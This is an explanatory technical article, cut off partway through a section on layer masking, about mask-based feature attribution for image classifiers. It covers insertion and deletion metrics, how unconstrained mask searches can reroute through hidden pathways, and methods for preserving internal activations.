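# Constraints that preserve internal activations in feature attribution methods for neural networks

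## Attribution by masking, and what hidden activations are

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a model by scoring how much each input feature mattered. For a photograph, the features are pixels, and the scores form an attribution map, or saliency map, usually shown as a heatmap over the photograph. One family of methods makes these maps by hiding part of the photograph, running the model again, and recording how the output changes. If a classifier gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.9 on the whole picture, and still gives it 0.9 when everything except the fish is black, then the fish is enough for the prediction.

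A neural network computes its answer through a very large number of intermediate values. A partly hidden photograph can produce the same answer as the full photograph through different intermediate values, which might matter when deciding whether the visible part is "enough".

### Inside an image classifier

VGG-16, an image classifier from Oxford University's Visual Geometry Group, is a convenient example. It turns a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph into probabilities for 1,000 categories. It is old, but attribution researchers still use it. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025), for example, uses VGG-16 and one other network for its main experiments.

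Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those of the layer before. Each number comes from one unit and is that unit's activation for the given input. VGG-16 has thirteen convolutional layers followed by three dense ones. All activations between the pixels and the category scores are hidden.

A unit in a convolutional layer takes input from only a three-by-three patch of positions in the previous layer. It multiplies each value in the patch by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A sum of 2.3 gives an activation of 2.3, and a sum of −1.7 gives an activation of 0. A unit with an activation of zero is inactive and contributes nothing to the next layer for that image, but a different image, or an altered version of the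 same one, may activate it.

A convolutional layer applies each set of weights at every position in the image. The units that share a set form a channel, which acts as one pattern detector repeated across the image, and the grid of their activations is a feature map. *Learning in Wilson-Cowan model for metapopulation* (2024) lists 64 channels for the first VGG-16 layers and 512 channels, on a 14 by 14 grid, for each of the last three convolutional layers. Each of those last three layers therefore has 100,352 activations per image.

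Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, developed a way to reveal the input patterns that excite a given channel's feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe the units of the last convolutional layers as responding to class-specific information, such as parts of objects. Training produces the weights without anyone assigning these roles, and a label like "fin detector" is a person's interpretation of a channel that may also respond to other things.

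The final layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each category, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The gradient of a category's score with respect to a value in the network, such as a pixel or a hidden activation, is the rate at which the score would change if that value rose slightly. Backpropagation computes all these gradients in a single pass from the output back to the input.

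### Masked inputs

A mask assigns each pixel a number from 0 to 1, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 replaces it. The replacement comes from a reference image, which might be black, a solid colour or a blurred copy of the photograph. Writing $x$ for the clean input, $r$ for the reference and $m$ for the mask, the masked input is

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot r,$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If a pixel has a red value of 200, the reference is black and the mask value is 0.25, the masked pixel has a red value of 50. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, use the same formula for perturbation methods in general. Blur sometimes gets a slightly different treatment, in which the mask sets how strongly to blur each pixel and there is no mixing of two finished images.

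### Searching for a mask

Early masking experiments used preset masks rather than searching for them. Zeiler and Fergus covered portions of the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The results are easy to interpret, but the method tests regions of a fixed size one at a time and can miss evidence that the network draws from two places together.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, turned the experiment into an optimisation problem. In what they call the preservation game, the goal is the smallest part of the image that keeps the target category's score $f_c$ high:

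$$\max_{m} \; f_c(\tilde{x}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{u} m(u),$$

where $u$ runs over the pixels. The sum is the area that the mask keeps, and $\lambda$ sets the price of keeping it. Without a price the problem is trivial, since a mask that keeps the whole photograph already retains the whole prediction. There is also a deletion game, with the aim reversed: remove as little as possible and make the score collapse. Fong and Vedaldi mostly used that version, on a network called GoogLeNet.

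The search uses gradient descent. Starting from an initial mask, the program builds the masked input, runs the network on it, backpropagates the objective to the mask values and adjusts each value slightly to improve the objective. Fong and Vedaldi repeated this 300 times per image. The network's weights stay fixed. The mask can influence the score only by changing hidden activations, but the objective has no term that constrains which activations change or by how much.

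Anyone can check the method's results by editing the picture. In one photograph of a truck, a rival method had highlighted the back bumper. Fong and Vedaldi blurred a box over the bumper, and the probability of the truck category rose from 0.717 to 0.850. In a picture in the category "chocolate sauce", their own mask picked out a spoon instead of the jar of sauce one might expect. When they perturbed each by hand, the spoon mattered more. They suspected that the training photographs contained more spoons than jars.

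The trouble was that an unrestricted search found odd masks. One drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup. Another was supposed to remove a pole and instead put sharp artefacts into the sky. Both destroyed the prediction, and neither said much about how the network handles ordinary photographs. Fong and Vedaldi responded with three safeguards:

- A smoothness penalty, the total variation of the mask, which makes abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values expensive.
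- A low-resolution mask. The search adjusts a grid of only 28 by 28 values, which the program then enlarges eightfold and blurs, so that pixel-level patterns are out of reach.
- Random jitter. The program shifts the mask against the image by up to three pixels at each step, so that a mask which works only in one exact position gains little.

They then tested how much the results depended on fine detail in the masks. They blurred the learned masks further, converted them to plain on-or-off shapes, and applied them to 5,000 images with three kinds of replacement: a constant colour, noise and blur. The target probability fell quickly with all three, including the two that were not used to learn the masks. This is decent evidence that the masks cover regions that matter and are not just tuned to one kind of replacement. However, the test measures only the output. All three safeguards restrict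 the shape of the mask, so a smooth, stable blob satisfies them regardless of what happens in the hidden layers.

### Extremal perturbations

The weights on the penalties caused a separate difficulty. A category score, an area and a measure of roughness have no common unit, so a different $\lambda$ gives a different mask and there is no clear way to say which is right. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, replaced the price on area with a fixed budget. For a chosen share $a$ of the image, they look for

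$$m_a = \operatorname*{argmax}_{m \in \mathcal{M},\; \text{area}(m) = a} f_c(\tilde{x}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is a family of masks that are smooth by construction. To hold the area at $a$, they sort the mask values and heavily penalise any difference from a list in which a share $a$ of the entries are ones and the rest zeros. This also pushes the mask towards clear yes-or-no decisions. They repeat the search for several areas, from 5 to 80 per cent of the image, and select the smallest one whose score reaches a threshold, normally the score of the clean input. That mask is the extremal perturbation.

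In principle, no smaller mask in the family would have been sufficient, but the result is somewhat weaker in practice because gradient descent may miss the best mask and the method tries only a handful of areas. Still, for 98.45 per cent of the validation images in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, the score never fell as the budget grew towards the selected area.

In one example, a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15 per cent of the image scored higher than the entire image. The mask may have removed distracting background, or it may have arranged the remaining pixels into a stronger stimulus than the porcupine itself. We can't tell which from the score, because it would be the same in either case.

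Fong and colleagues also applied the idea inside the network, with a mask over the 528 channels of one GoogLeNet layer. In the example they show, 25 channels were enough to match the clean score. This mask multiplies activations already computed from the clean image, so it can only lower them at that layer. A mask on pixels can raise any activation, because the network processes the altered image from the first layer.

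Three other methods of making maps are standard comparisons. The gradient method (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*) scores each pixel by the gradient of the category score with respect to that pixel. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju and colleagues) weights each feature map of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, sums the weighted maps, and keeps the positive part as a coarse heatmap. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) averages thousands of random masks, each weighted by the probability the network gives the target category when that mask is applied.

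### Insertion and deletion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues also supplied the usual way to compare maps. Rank the pixels by the map. For insertion, start from the reference and add pixels of the photograph, highest-ranked first; for deletion, start from the photograph and remove them in the same order. At every step, record the probability $p$ of the target category. In the form that Zhang and McMillan use, each score is an average over a set $Q$ of replaced fractions $q$:

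$$\text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} p\big(x \text{ with the lowest-ranked share } q \text{ replaced}\big)$$

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} p\big(x \text{ with the highest-ranked share } q \text{ replaced}\big)$$

A good map has high insertion and low deletion. Here are invented values for the goldfish photograph, with five steps:

| Share of top-ranked pixels added or removed | Probability after adding | Probability after removing |
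|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| **Average** | **0.67** | **0.20** |

The insertion score is 3.35 / 5 = 0.67, and the deletion score is 1.00 / 5 = 0.20. Most of the room for improvement is in the first rows. If a map's top tenth of pixels brought the probability to 0.70 instead of 0.20 and nothing else changed, its insertion score would be 0.77.

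The deletion and insertion scores can rank maps differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes this to the image each test starts from. Deletion starts from the real photograph and stays close to it for the first steps, which suits sharp, compact maps. Insertion starts from a very unnatural image, and more spread-out maps score better because they add secondary evidence early. The paper prefers deletion for this reason.

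Absolute scores also depend on the test, so they can be safely compared only within a single table. On VGG-16 and ImageNet, Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image and reported insertion scores of 0.666 for RISE and 0.615 for Grad-CAM. Zhang and McMillan started from a constant reference and got 0.431 for RISE and 0.453 for Grad-CAM, which reverses the order. The two tests also differ in other details, so the reversal may have more than one cause.

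### Two kinds of faithfulness

A map is faithful, in the usual sense, if it reflects what the model does, whether or not a person would have reasoned that way. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road. A map that highlights the road is correct, even though it would score lower when compared with hand-drawn outlines of the car. Insertion and deletion avoid this problem because they test the map only against the model.

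However, they measure only the model's output. Zhang and McMillan therefore distinguish output faithfulness, the degree to which the features that a map ranks highly control the model's output, from internal faithfulness, the degree to which that control runs through the hidden features that produced the clean prediction. Suppose the clean goldfish photograph gets its score mainly from channels that respond to scales and fins. A mask that keeps the score high through those channels has both kinds of faithfulness. If the mask instead keeps the score high through channels that were at zero on the clean photograph, the insertion score can be just as good, but the map no longer explains the original prediction. Internal faithfulness is a matter of degree because blacking out half of a picture is bound to change some activations.

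Activation preservation requires a mask to keep the hidden activations close to their values on the clean input, in addition to keeping the target score high. This is meant to exclude masks that recover the score through hidden features that did not support the clean prediction, a failure that Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting.

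## How a mask can score well for the wrong reason

### A network with three inputs

Pathway rerouting is easiest to follow in a network small enough to work out by hand. This one has three input features, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1), \qquad y = 2h_1 + 3h_2.$$

On the clean input (2, 1, 1), $h_1$ is 3. The sum inside $h_2$ is 1 − 2 = −1, so $h_2$ is inactive and the whole output of 6 comes from $h_1$.

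The usual way to measure how much $x_1$ mattered is to set it to 0 and run the network again. $h_1$ drops to 1, which lowers the output by 4. But $x_1$ was also suppressing $h_2$, which now rises to 1 and adds 3 to the output. The output is 5, so $x_1$ seems to have contributed 1. If we repeat the experiment and hold $h_2$ at 0, its clean value, the output is 2, so $x_1$ contributed 4.

Both numbers are correct. They differ in whether the experiment allows hidden activity that the clean input never produced. The same choice affects some other combinations of features:

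| Features kept (the rest set to 0) | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | Output with $h_2$ held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3$ | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

$x_3$ contributed nothing to the clean output. Yet $x_3$ alone gives 3, which is more than $x_2$ alone gives, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ together retain five sixths of the output. Removal also ranks $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the wrong order. Removing $x_2$ lowers the output by 2 and removing $x_1$ lowers it by only 1, although $x_1$ contributed twice as much to $h_1$ as $x_2$ did.

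The network does output 5 for $(0, 1, 1)$, so a method that reports this is correct. But this doesn't show that $x_2$ and $x_3$ explain the clean prediction of 6, because most of the 5 comes through $h_2$, which had no part in that prediction (pathway rerouting).

A trained classifier has many units like $h_2$. Blacking out a patch of a photograph removes whatever was inhibiting them, and the borders between kept and replaced pixels form patterns that were not in the photograph. Searching for a mask also resembles searching for an adversarial example, an image with tiny changes computed to make a classifier give the wrong label. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, analyzed such examples region by region and found that some changes mainly lowered the true label's logit, while others mainly raised the wrong label's logit.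 A mask could similarly add new evidence for the label the network had already chosen, and the score would not reveal this because the label would still be right.

### Optimising the insertion score directly

Zhang and McMillan wanted to find which maps score best on insertion when the search has no other constraints. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), optimizes the insertion score about as directly as gradient descent permits. Because the insertion score evaluates one ranking at several areas, EQO learns a series of masks, each containing the one before.

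Let $q$ be the share of the image that the reference replaces and $N$ the number of pixels. For each of the five shares 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, EQO minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(m_q) = -f_c\big(m_q \odot x + (1 - m_q) \odot r\big) \;+\; \beta \,\Big|\sum_u m_q(u) - (1-q)N\Big|.$$

The target category's logit $f_c$ enters with a minus sign, so lowering the loss raises the logit. The other term is an area penalty, which is zero only if the mask keeps exactly $1-q$ of the image. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Zhang and McMillan use, missing the target area by 100 pixels' worth adds as much to the loss as a 10-point drop in the logit.

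The procedure works from the smallest kept area to the largest:

1. Start at $q = 0.9$, where the mask should keep a tenth of the image, with every mask value at 0.
2. Adjust the mask by gradient descent for 100 steps, each with a new random solid colour as the reference, so that the mask does not become tuned to one background.
3. Go on to $q = 0.7$. The new mask is the old one plus an increment, $m_{0.7} = m_{0.9} + \delta_{0.7}$, and the search adjusts only the increment. After each step the program clips every value of $\delta_{0.7}$ to the range from 0 to $1 - m_{0.9}$.
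4. Continue in the same way down to $q = 0.1$, then average the five masks into one map.

Increments cannot be negative, so a pixel's value never decreases from a smaller mask to a larger one. The upper limit on the increment keeps every mask value at or below 1. Each pixel's values are then averaged across the masks, and the averages rank the pixels. A pixel that the smallest mask keeps in full scores 1. With five masks, a pixel with values 0, 0.4, 1, 1, 1 scores 0.68, and one that is nonzero only in the largest mask scores at most 0.2.

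The objective closely resembles the insertion test, but the search uses soft masks and the raw logit instead of whole pixels and probabilities.

Zhang and McMillan tested the construction on VGG-16 with a gradient filter, where the default version scores 0.512 on insertion. Replacing the nested series with a simple area penalty gave 0.464 at best, and forcing the masks to be binary during the search gave 0.128. Changing the number of levels had much less effect, with three levels scoring 0.509 and nine scoring 0.532.

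Without the filter, EQO has no smoothness penalty or coarse grid, so only the target score determines the mask. Zhang and McMillan call this version Unconstrained EQO and present it as a diagnostic tool, not an explanation method. They point out that extremal perturbations without their extra constraints would come from the same kind of search.

They tested it on two classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 3,000 ImageNet photographs for each. ResNet-50 is deeper, and each of its blocks adds its input to its output. FG-VCE scored best on insertion among the eleven comparison methods. Other researchers designed it to explain confusions between similar categories.

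| Method | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained EQO | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.849 | 0.207 |
| FG-VCE | 0.487 | 0.114 | 0.566 | 0.149 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.473 | 0.130 | 0.516 | 0.149 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.103 | 0.480 | 0.125 |

A method that optimises the insertion score ought to score highest on it, but the margin is large. On photographs of birds, the lead was smaller with VGG-16 (0.778 against 0.738) but large again with ResNet-50 (0.772 against 0.615).

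The deletion scores are more informative because EQO does not optimise them. If the top-ranked pixels were the evidence behind the clean prediction, removing them from the real photograph should make the probability fall early. Instead, Unconstrained EQO has the worst deletion score of all the methods on both networks. Rerouting would produce this pattern, but so would redundancy, and deletion can't distinguish between them. A photograph may contain several pieces of evidence that are each sufficient for the prediction, so the prediction can stay the same when one is removed.

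Combining the insertion and deletion scores does not help much either. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that optimises the areas under both curves, and it measures faithfulness as insertion minus deletion. On Zhang and McMillan's numbers, Unconstrained EQO would still come first by that measure despite its poor deletion scores, with 0.544 on VGG-16 and 0.642 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.386 and 0.424 for the best comparison methods. A review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), describes another weakness of this kind in output metrics, where a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM can beat leading methods on existing faithfulness metrics.

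The choice of reference may explain a mask's score. In the main comparison, EQO generates its maps with random colours, while the test replaces pixels with a constant zero. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that the choice of reference strongly affects insertion and deletion results, as well as the ranking of methods.

Zhang and McMillan compared Unconstrained EQO with FEI-VM, which is EQO plus a filter that blocks updates pushing hidden activations away from their clean values. They ran both on 500 photographs with VGG-16, using the same reference to generate each map and to test it. With a zero reference, Unconstrained EQO had an insertion score of 0.682 and FEI-VM had 0.487, a gap of 0.194 when calculated from the unrounded scores (95 per cent confidence interval 0.171 to 0.217). With a blurred reference, the scores were 0.888 and 0.628, a gap of 0.260 (0.236 to 0.283).

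A mismatch between references therefore does not explain the gap. But almost any constraint that affects a search will lower the best score it can reach. The 0.194 and 0.260 measure how much this constraint lowered the score, and some of that drop could come from good evidence that the filter made harder to use. Finding out how much of the gap is due to rerouting requires an intervention inside the network, such as the one used to compute the ratio ρ, which switches off the channels that supported the clean prediction. Zhang and McMillan also note that they showed the exploit only for zero, blurred and solid-colour references, and that more realistic replacements might leave less room for it.

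### Explaining a category that is not in the picture

There is a simpler way to catch a search inventing evidence, which is to ask it to explain a label that the image does not support. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, did this six years before Zhang and McMillan, while developing a masking method called FGVis. They took 1,000 random ImageNet validation images, considering only those on which the network gave the true category a probability of at least 0.995. The target was the category that the network thought least likely. (If that happened to be the network's answer for an empty grey image, they took the next least likely.)

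The search started from a mask of zeros, which leaves plain grey, and restored parts of the photograph to maximise the target's probability. Wagner and colleagues removed the usual penalty for keeping pixels, deliberately making the test easy to fail. A sound method should have returned a nearly empty mask, because the photograph contained nothing of the target.

| Network | Target category produced, no defence | Target category produced, with defence |
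|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% | 0.2% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 0.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% |

The defence is a gradient filter that keeps each hidden activation between zero and its clean value. Two images got past the filter on VGG-16, both with low confidence. Wagner and colleagues assume these images contained some real evidence for the target.

The paper's example uses a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard. The undefended search made the network classify it as a "limousine" with a probability of 1, using structures so faint that the mask had to be amplified sevenfold to make them visible. When the search was run for the correct label, "agama", the undefended mask was much sparser than the defended one. The paper's tentative explanation is that the search had added structures here too, and so needed to keep less of the lizard. If so, the search can also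 add artificial evidence for a correct label, where it would probably go unnoticed.

The 100 per cent figure should be interpreted with caution, however, because FGVis gives its mask far more freedom than most masking methods do. Each pixel has three mask values, one per colour channel, so the mask can tint a pixel as well as fade it. On VGG-16 that makes 150,528 adjustable values per image, with no smoothness requirement and, in this experiment, no penalty on mask area.

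Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, found the problem in a more restricted setting, with one mask value per pixel and a smoothness penalty. In one example, the classifier correctly labelled a small photograph of a bird with a probability of at least 0.99 and gave "frog" no more than 0.00001. A mask optimised for "frog" brought the average frog probability in the insertion test to 0.71. A "cat" mask on a photograph of a ship reached 0.18. The pixels that these masks kept were unchanged from the photograph, but Gupta and colleagues explain that the positions of the grey pixels can also carry a signal.

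They borrow two terms from logic, calling a masking method complete if it can justify the labels to which the network gives high probability, and sound if it cannot justify the others. A label's soundness score is $f/g$, capped at 1, where $f$ is the probability the network gives the label on the clean image and $g$ is the insertion score of the label's mask. They set a small minimum for $f$ so that negligible probabilities do not dominate. In one photograph, the network gave "desktop computer" a probability of 0.13, and a weakly smoothed mask raised it to an average of 0.29, so the soundness score was roughly 0.44.

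Across 1,000 images from a ten-category subset of ImageNet, cutting the weight of the smoothness penalty from 0.01 to 0.001 raised the insertion score from 0.74 to 0.80 but lowered worst-case soundness from 0.84 to 0.65. This drop in soundness is a reason to use Fong and Vedaldi's smoothness penalty regardless of how natural the masks look.

However, soundness cannot show whether a particular map for the right label contains false evidence, and this is the case where rerouting matters most. Suppose the network gives "goldfish" a probability of 0.99 on the clean photograph. An insertion score cannot exceed 1, so the soundness score for "goldfish" cannot fall below 0.99, regardless of how the masked inputs pass through the network. The test can still expose a method that creates false evidence for wrong labels.

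### The overinterpretation objection

The odd masks described so far may come from a fault in the search, but they could also correctly show a fault in the network. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) argue for the second explanation in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They looked for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of unaltered pixels that keep a classifier's confidence above a threshold when all other pixels are masked. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed on average only 9 per cent of the pixels to stay at least 90 per cent confident. In a picture of a pizza, those pixels were mainly on the plate and the table, and in a picture of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

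On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, three kinds of classifier stayed at least 99 per cent confident when given, on average, fewer than 5 per cent of an image's pixels. When Carter and colleagues kept exactly 5 per cent, the classifiers were on average slightly more confident than on the full images. People who saw the same reduced images classified 19.2 per cent of them correctly, not far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

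Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the remnants. With 5 per cent of the pixels, a ResNet-18 reached 94.96 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images cut down in the same way, compared with 95.17 per cent when trained and tested on full images. With a random 5 per cent, its accuracy was 51.27 per cent. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 71.4 per cent with a tenth of each image. They conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns of the datasets, which a network may well rely on. If it does, a faithful method should return what looks like nonsense, and a method that adjusts its maps to suit human expectations may persuade people that the model works as intended. Gupta and colleagues similarly say that what a person takes for an artefact may matter to the network.

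This is a serious objection to rejecting Unconstrained EQO because its maps are fragmented. It might even count against activation preservation itself, if the constraint happens to keep only the part of the network's evidence that looks reasonable to people.

The retraining result is less decisive than it looks. Carter and colleagues chose the pixels for each image, including test images, using a network that had already classified it. The positions of the chosen pixels may therefore encode the label, as Gupta and colleagues describe, and a new network could learn to predict the label from them. Random subsets don't control for this, because their positions contain no information about the label.

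Another of their results points to quirks of individual networks. One ResNet-18 classified its own 5 per cent remnants with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second ResNet-18, trained in the same way from a different starting point, classified them with only 25.8 per cent accuracy. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that many different patterns are available and each network relies on its own. They may be right, but we would also expect this result if the selection had found ways of triggering one particular network.

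Even if the objection is right about the networks, an attribution map is a local explanation. Wagner and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which highlight the evidence for a decision on one input, from global ones, which characterise the model's behaviour over all inputs. "These scattered pixels on black also yield goldfish" is a true statement about the model, just as "(0, 1, 1) yields 5" is true of the three-input network, but it explains the prediction on the full photograph only if those pixels helped to produce that prediction. Zhang and McMillan state this condition in terms of the computation. In their view, a masked input may change the hidden activations, but the change does harm if the score stops relying on whatever hidden features lay behind the original prediction, or if evidence for the target appears even though the image contains none.

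Sufficiency alone doesn't show whether the pixels in a mask contributed to the label on the full image. Byra and Skibbe (2025), in *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations*, searched repeatedly for masks that support the same label without overlapping the earlier ones. They found five for one photograph of a boat. The early ones covered parts of the boat, and the fifth covered sky and water. These masks are consistent with the network using all five regions at once on the full photograph, but also with it using the sky and water only when the boat is missing.

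The reply does not justify discarding maps because they look ugly. If a scattering of background pixels preserves the score through channels that supported the clean prediction, the map is internally faithful and the network really does rely on irrelevant pixels. Carter and colleagues measured only outputs, so their subsets could preserve the score through those same channels, through other channels, or through a mixture of both. Finding out would require examining the hidden layers.

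It also applies only to local claims. An engineer who wants to know what else might trigger the "traffic light" category is asking a global question, and a rerouted mask is useful for answering it. The limousine in the lizard, for example, is a real weakness of VGG-16.

It is also unclear how much departure from the original activations is too much, since many changes make no difference. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, study the same difficulty in experiments that edit hidden activations directly. If the edit adds a vector $v$ to the activations $h$, and the next layer's weights $W$ satisfy $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and the next layer receives the same input as before. They call such divergence harmless, and reserve "pernicious" for divergence that activates hidden pathways or causes behavioural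 changes that go unnoticed in the experiment. Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the claim being tested, because an edit that leaves the layer's total unchanged still alters the individual products that make up that total, and so would undermine a claim about those products. Zhang and McMillan concede that their measures rank methods but set no threshold at which a deviation changes what a map explains.

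Researchers don't yet know how often rerouting happens in models that haven't been altered to encourage it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) gave language models extra pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, then applied a standard technique that uses optimisation to learn which direction of a hidden state to edit. When the planted pathways showed up as unusual activity in single units, they supplied most of the decision in 81 to 100 per cent of the technique's successes on a task about choosing "he" or "she". In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits depended on such activity, but the figure was about 30 per cent for one restricted version of the technique on a grammar task in another model, Qwen2.5-7B.

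Optimisation evidently finds these pathways when they exist, but models seem to differ a good deal in how many they have. The figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are also low partly because the detector can miss a pathway if each of its units stays within its normal range. These figures are weak reassurance about image classifiers, because they come from edits to a hidden state at a single position in a sentence. A mask with a separate value for every pixel gives optimisation many more values to adjust.

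## Masking pixels with less disturbance to hidden layers

Some hidden units activate on a masked image because of the replacement pixels. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(left pixel − right pixel) outputs 0 everywhere on a strip of clear sky in which every pixel has a brightness of 0.8. If a mask turns the right half of the strip black, the unit outputs 0.8 at the border. If the mask uses mid-grey (0.5) instead, it outputs 0.3. A classifier has many such edge detectors, and later layers build on them. Removing pixels more carefully should therefore keep some activations closer to their values on the original image, without any change to the search objective.

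### Choosing a replacement

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured how much these artefacts affect predictions. As they blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton", whatever the photograph showed. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first. Once a quarter of the image was blacked out, they were mostly unrelated to the subject. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

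Masking with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. The random colours that EQO draws during its search do not move the mask's border, so the border can still activate units that respond to edges of any colour. The maps do not depend much on which colours are drawn, at least with a gradient filter in place. When Zhang and McMillan made FEI-VM maps of 100 photographs with three colour sequences, the top-ranked fifth of pixels in each map overlapped by 0.913 on average (shared area divided by combined area).

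Blur avoids sharp borders and keeps the local colour, so the unit in the sky strip would stay at 0. Jain and colleagues found less bias with blur than with constant colours, though some bias remained. But they could roughly recognise the subjects of completely blurred photographs. Hidden units that respond to coarse shapes may therefore stay active, in which case the mask has only partly removed the region.

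Generated infill uses a generative model to fill the masked region with plausible content, so the whole picture looks natural. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) point out in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that if the mask covers a dog's snout, the most likely completion is another snout. The units that respond to snouts then stay near their values on the original image because the filled picture again contains a snout.

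The three-input network from the previous section shows both risks. Its clean input is (2, 1, 1), and its second hidden unit, $h_2$, is inactive on that input. Suppose we remove $x_1$ by replacing it with a value $r$:

| Replacement $r$ for $x_1$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output | Output with $h_2$ held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
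| 2 (the clean value) | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

A replacement value of 0 switches on $h_2$. A value of 1 keeps $h_2$ off while removing part of the evidence. A value of 2 leaves the activations unchanged because it removes none of the evidence. A small change in activations is therefore a good sign only if the replacement has removed the feature, and in a trained network we have no table like this one to check whether it has.

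*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) proposes noisy linear imputation, a compromise that needs little computation and is the core of the evaluation method ROAD (Remove and Debias). It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours, where each of the four direct neighbours has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. If the direct neighbours are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 and the diagonal ones are 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, the new value is 2.4/6 + 2.4/12 = 0.6. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to detect the exact linear relation. The filled area has soft borders and almost no texture.

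Rong and colleagues were concerned that the shape of a mask could reveal an image's class. A network they trained on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values, reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for full images. When the masked pixels were filled with a constant, a small network could find them almost without error, so hidden layers can use the mask's outline as evidence. Linear imputation made the replaced pixels much harder to find.

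Changing the fill also had a large effect on evaluation. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most relevant pixels first, then ranked them again by removing the least relevant first. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a constant fill and 0.58 with linear imputation, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Earlier researchers had dealt with masking artefacts by retraining the classifier on masked images, which is slow and means testing a different model. With imputation, the rankings with and without retraining nearly agreed (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders), and skipping the retraining cut computing time by about 99 per cent. These results concern outputs and rankings, so they are only indirect evidence that imputation keeps hidden activations close to their clean values.

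### Layer masking

A convolutional network slides its filters over every position, so it cannot simply leave a hole in the image. Balasubramanian and Feizi's answer, layer masking, carries a mask of zeros and ones through the network alongside the activations. At each convolutional or pooling layer, the program does the following:

1. It sets the removed positions to zero.
2. It fills the removed positions next to the border with the average of their kept neighbours, then fills the next ring from those values, and continues until the padding is as wide as the layer's filter. Balasubramanian and Feizi call this neighbour padding.
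3. It applies the layer with its original weights.
4. It updates the mask. An output position counts as kept if the filter covered at least one kept position.

For a layer $g$ with a filter of width $k$, this gives

$$g_m(x, m) = \big(g(\text{Pad}_k(x, m)),\; \text{MaxPool}_k(m)\big),$$

where MaxPool takes the largest mask value under the filter.

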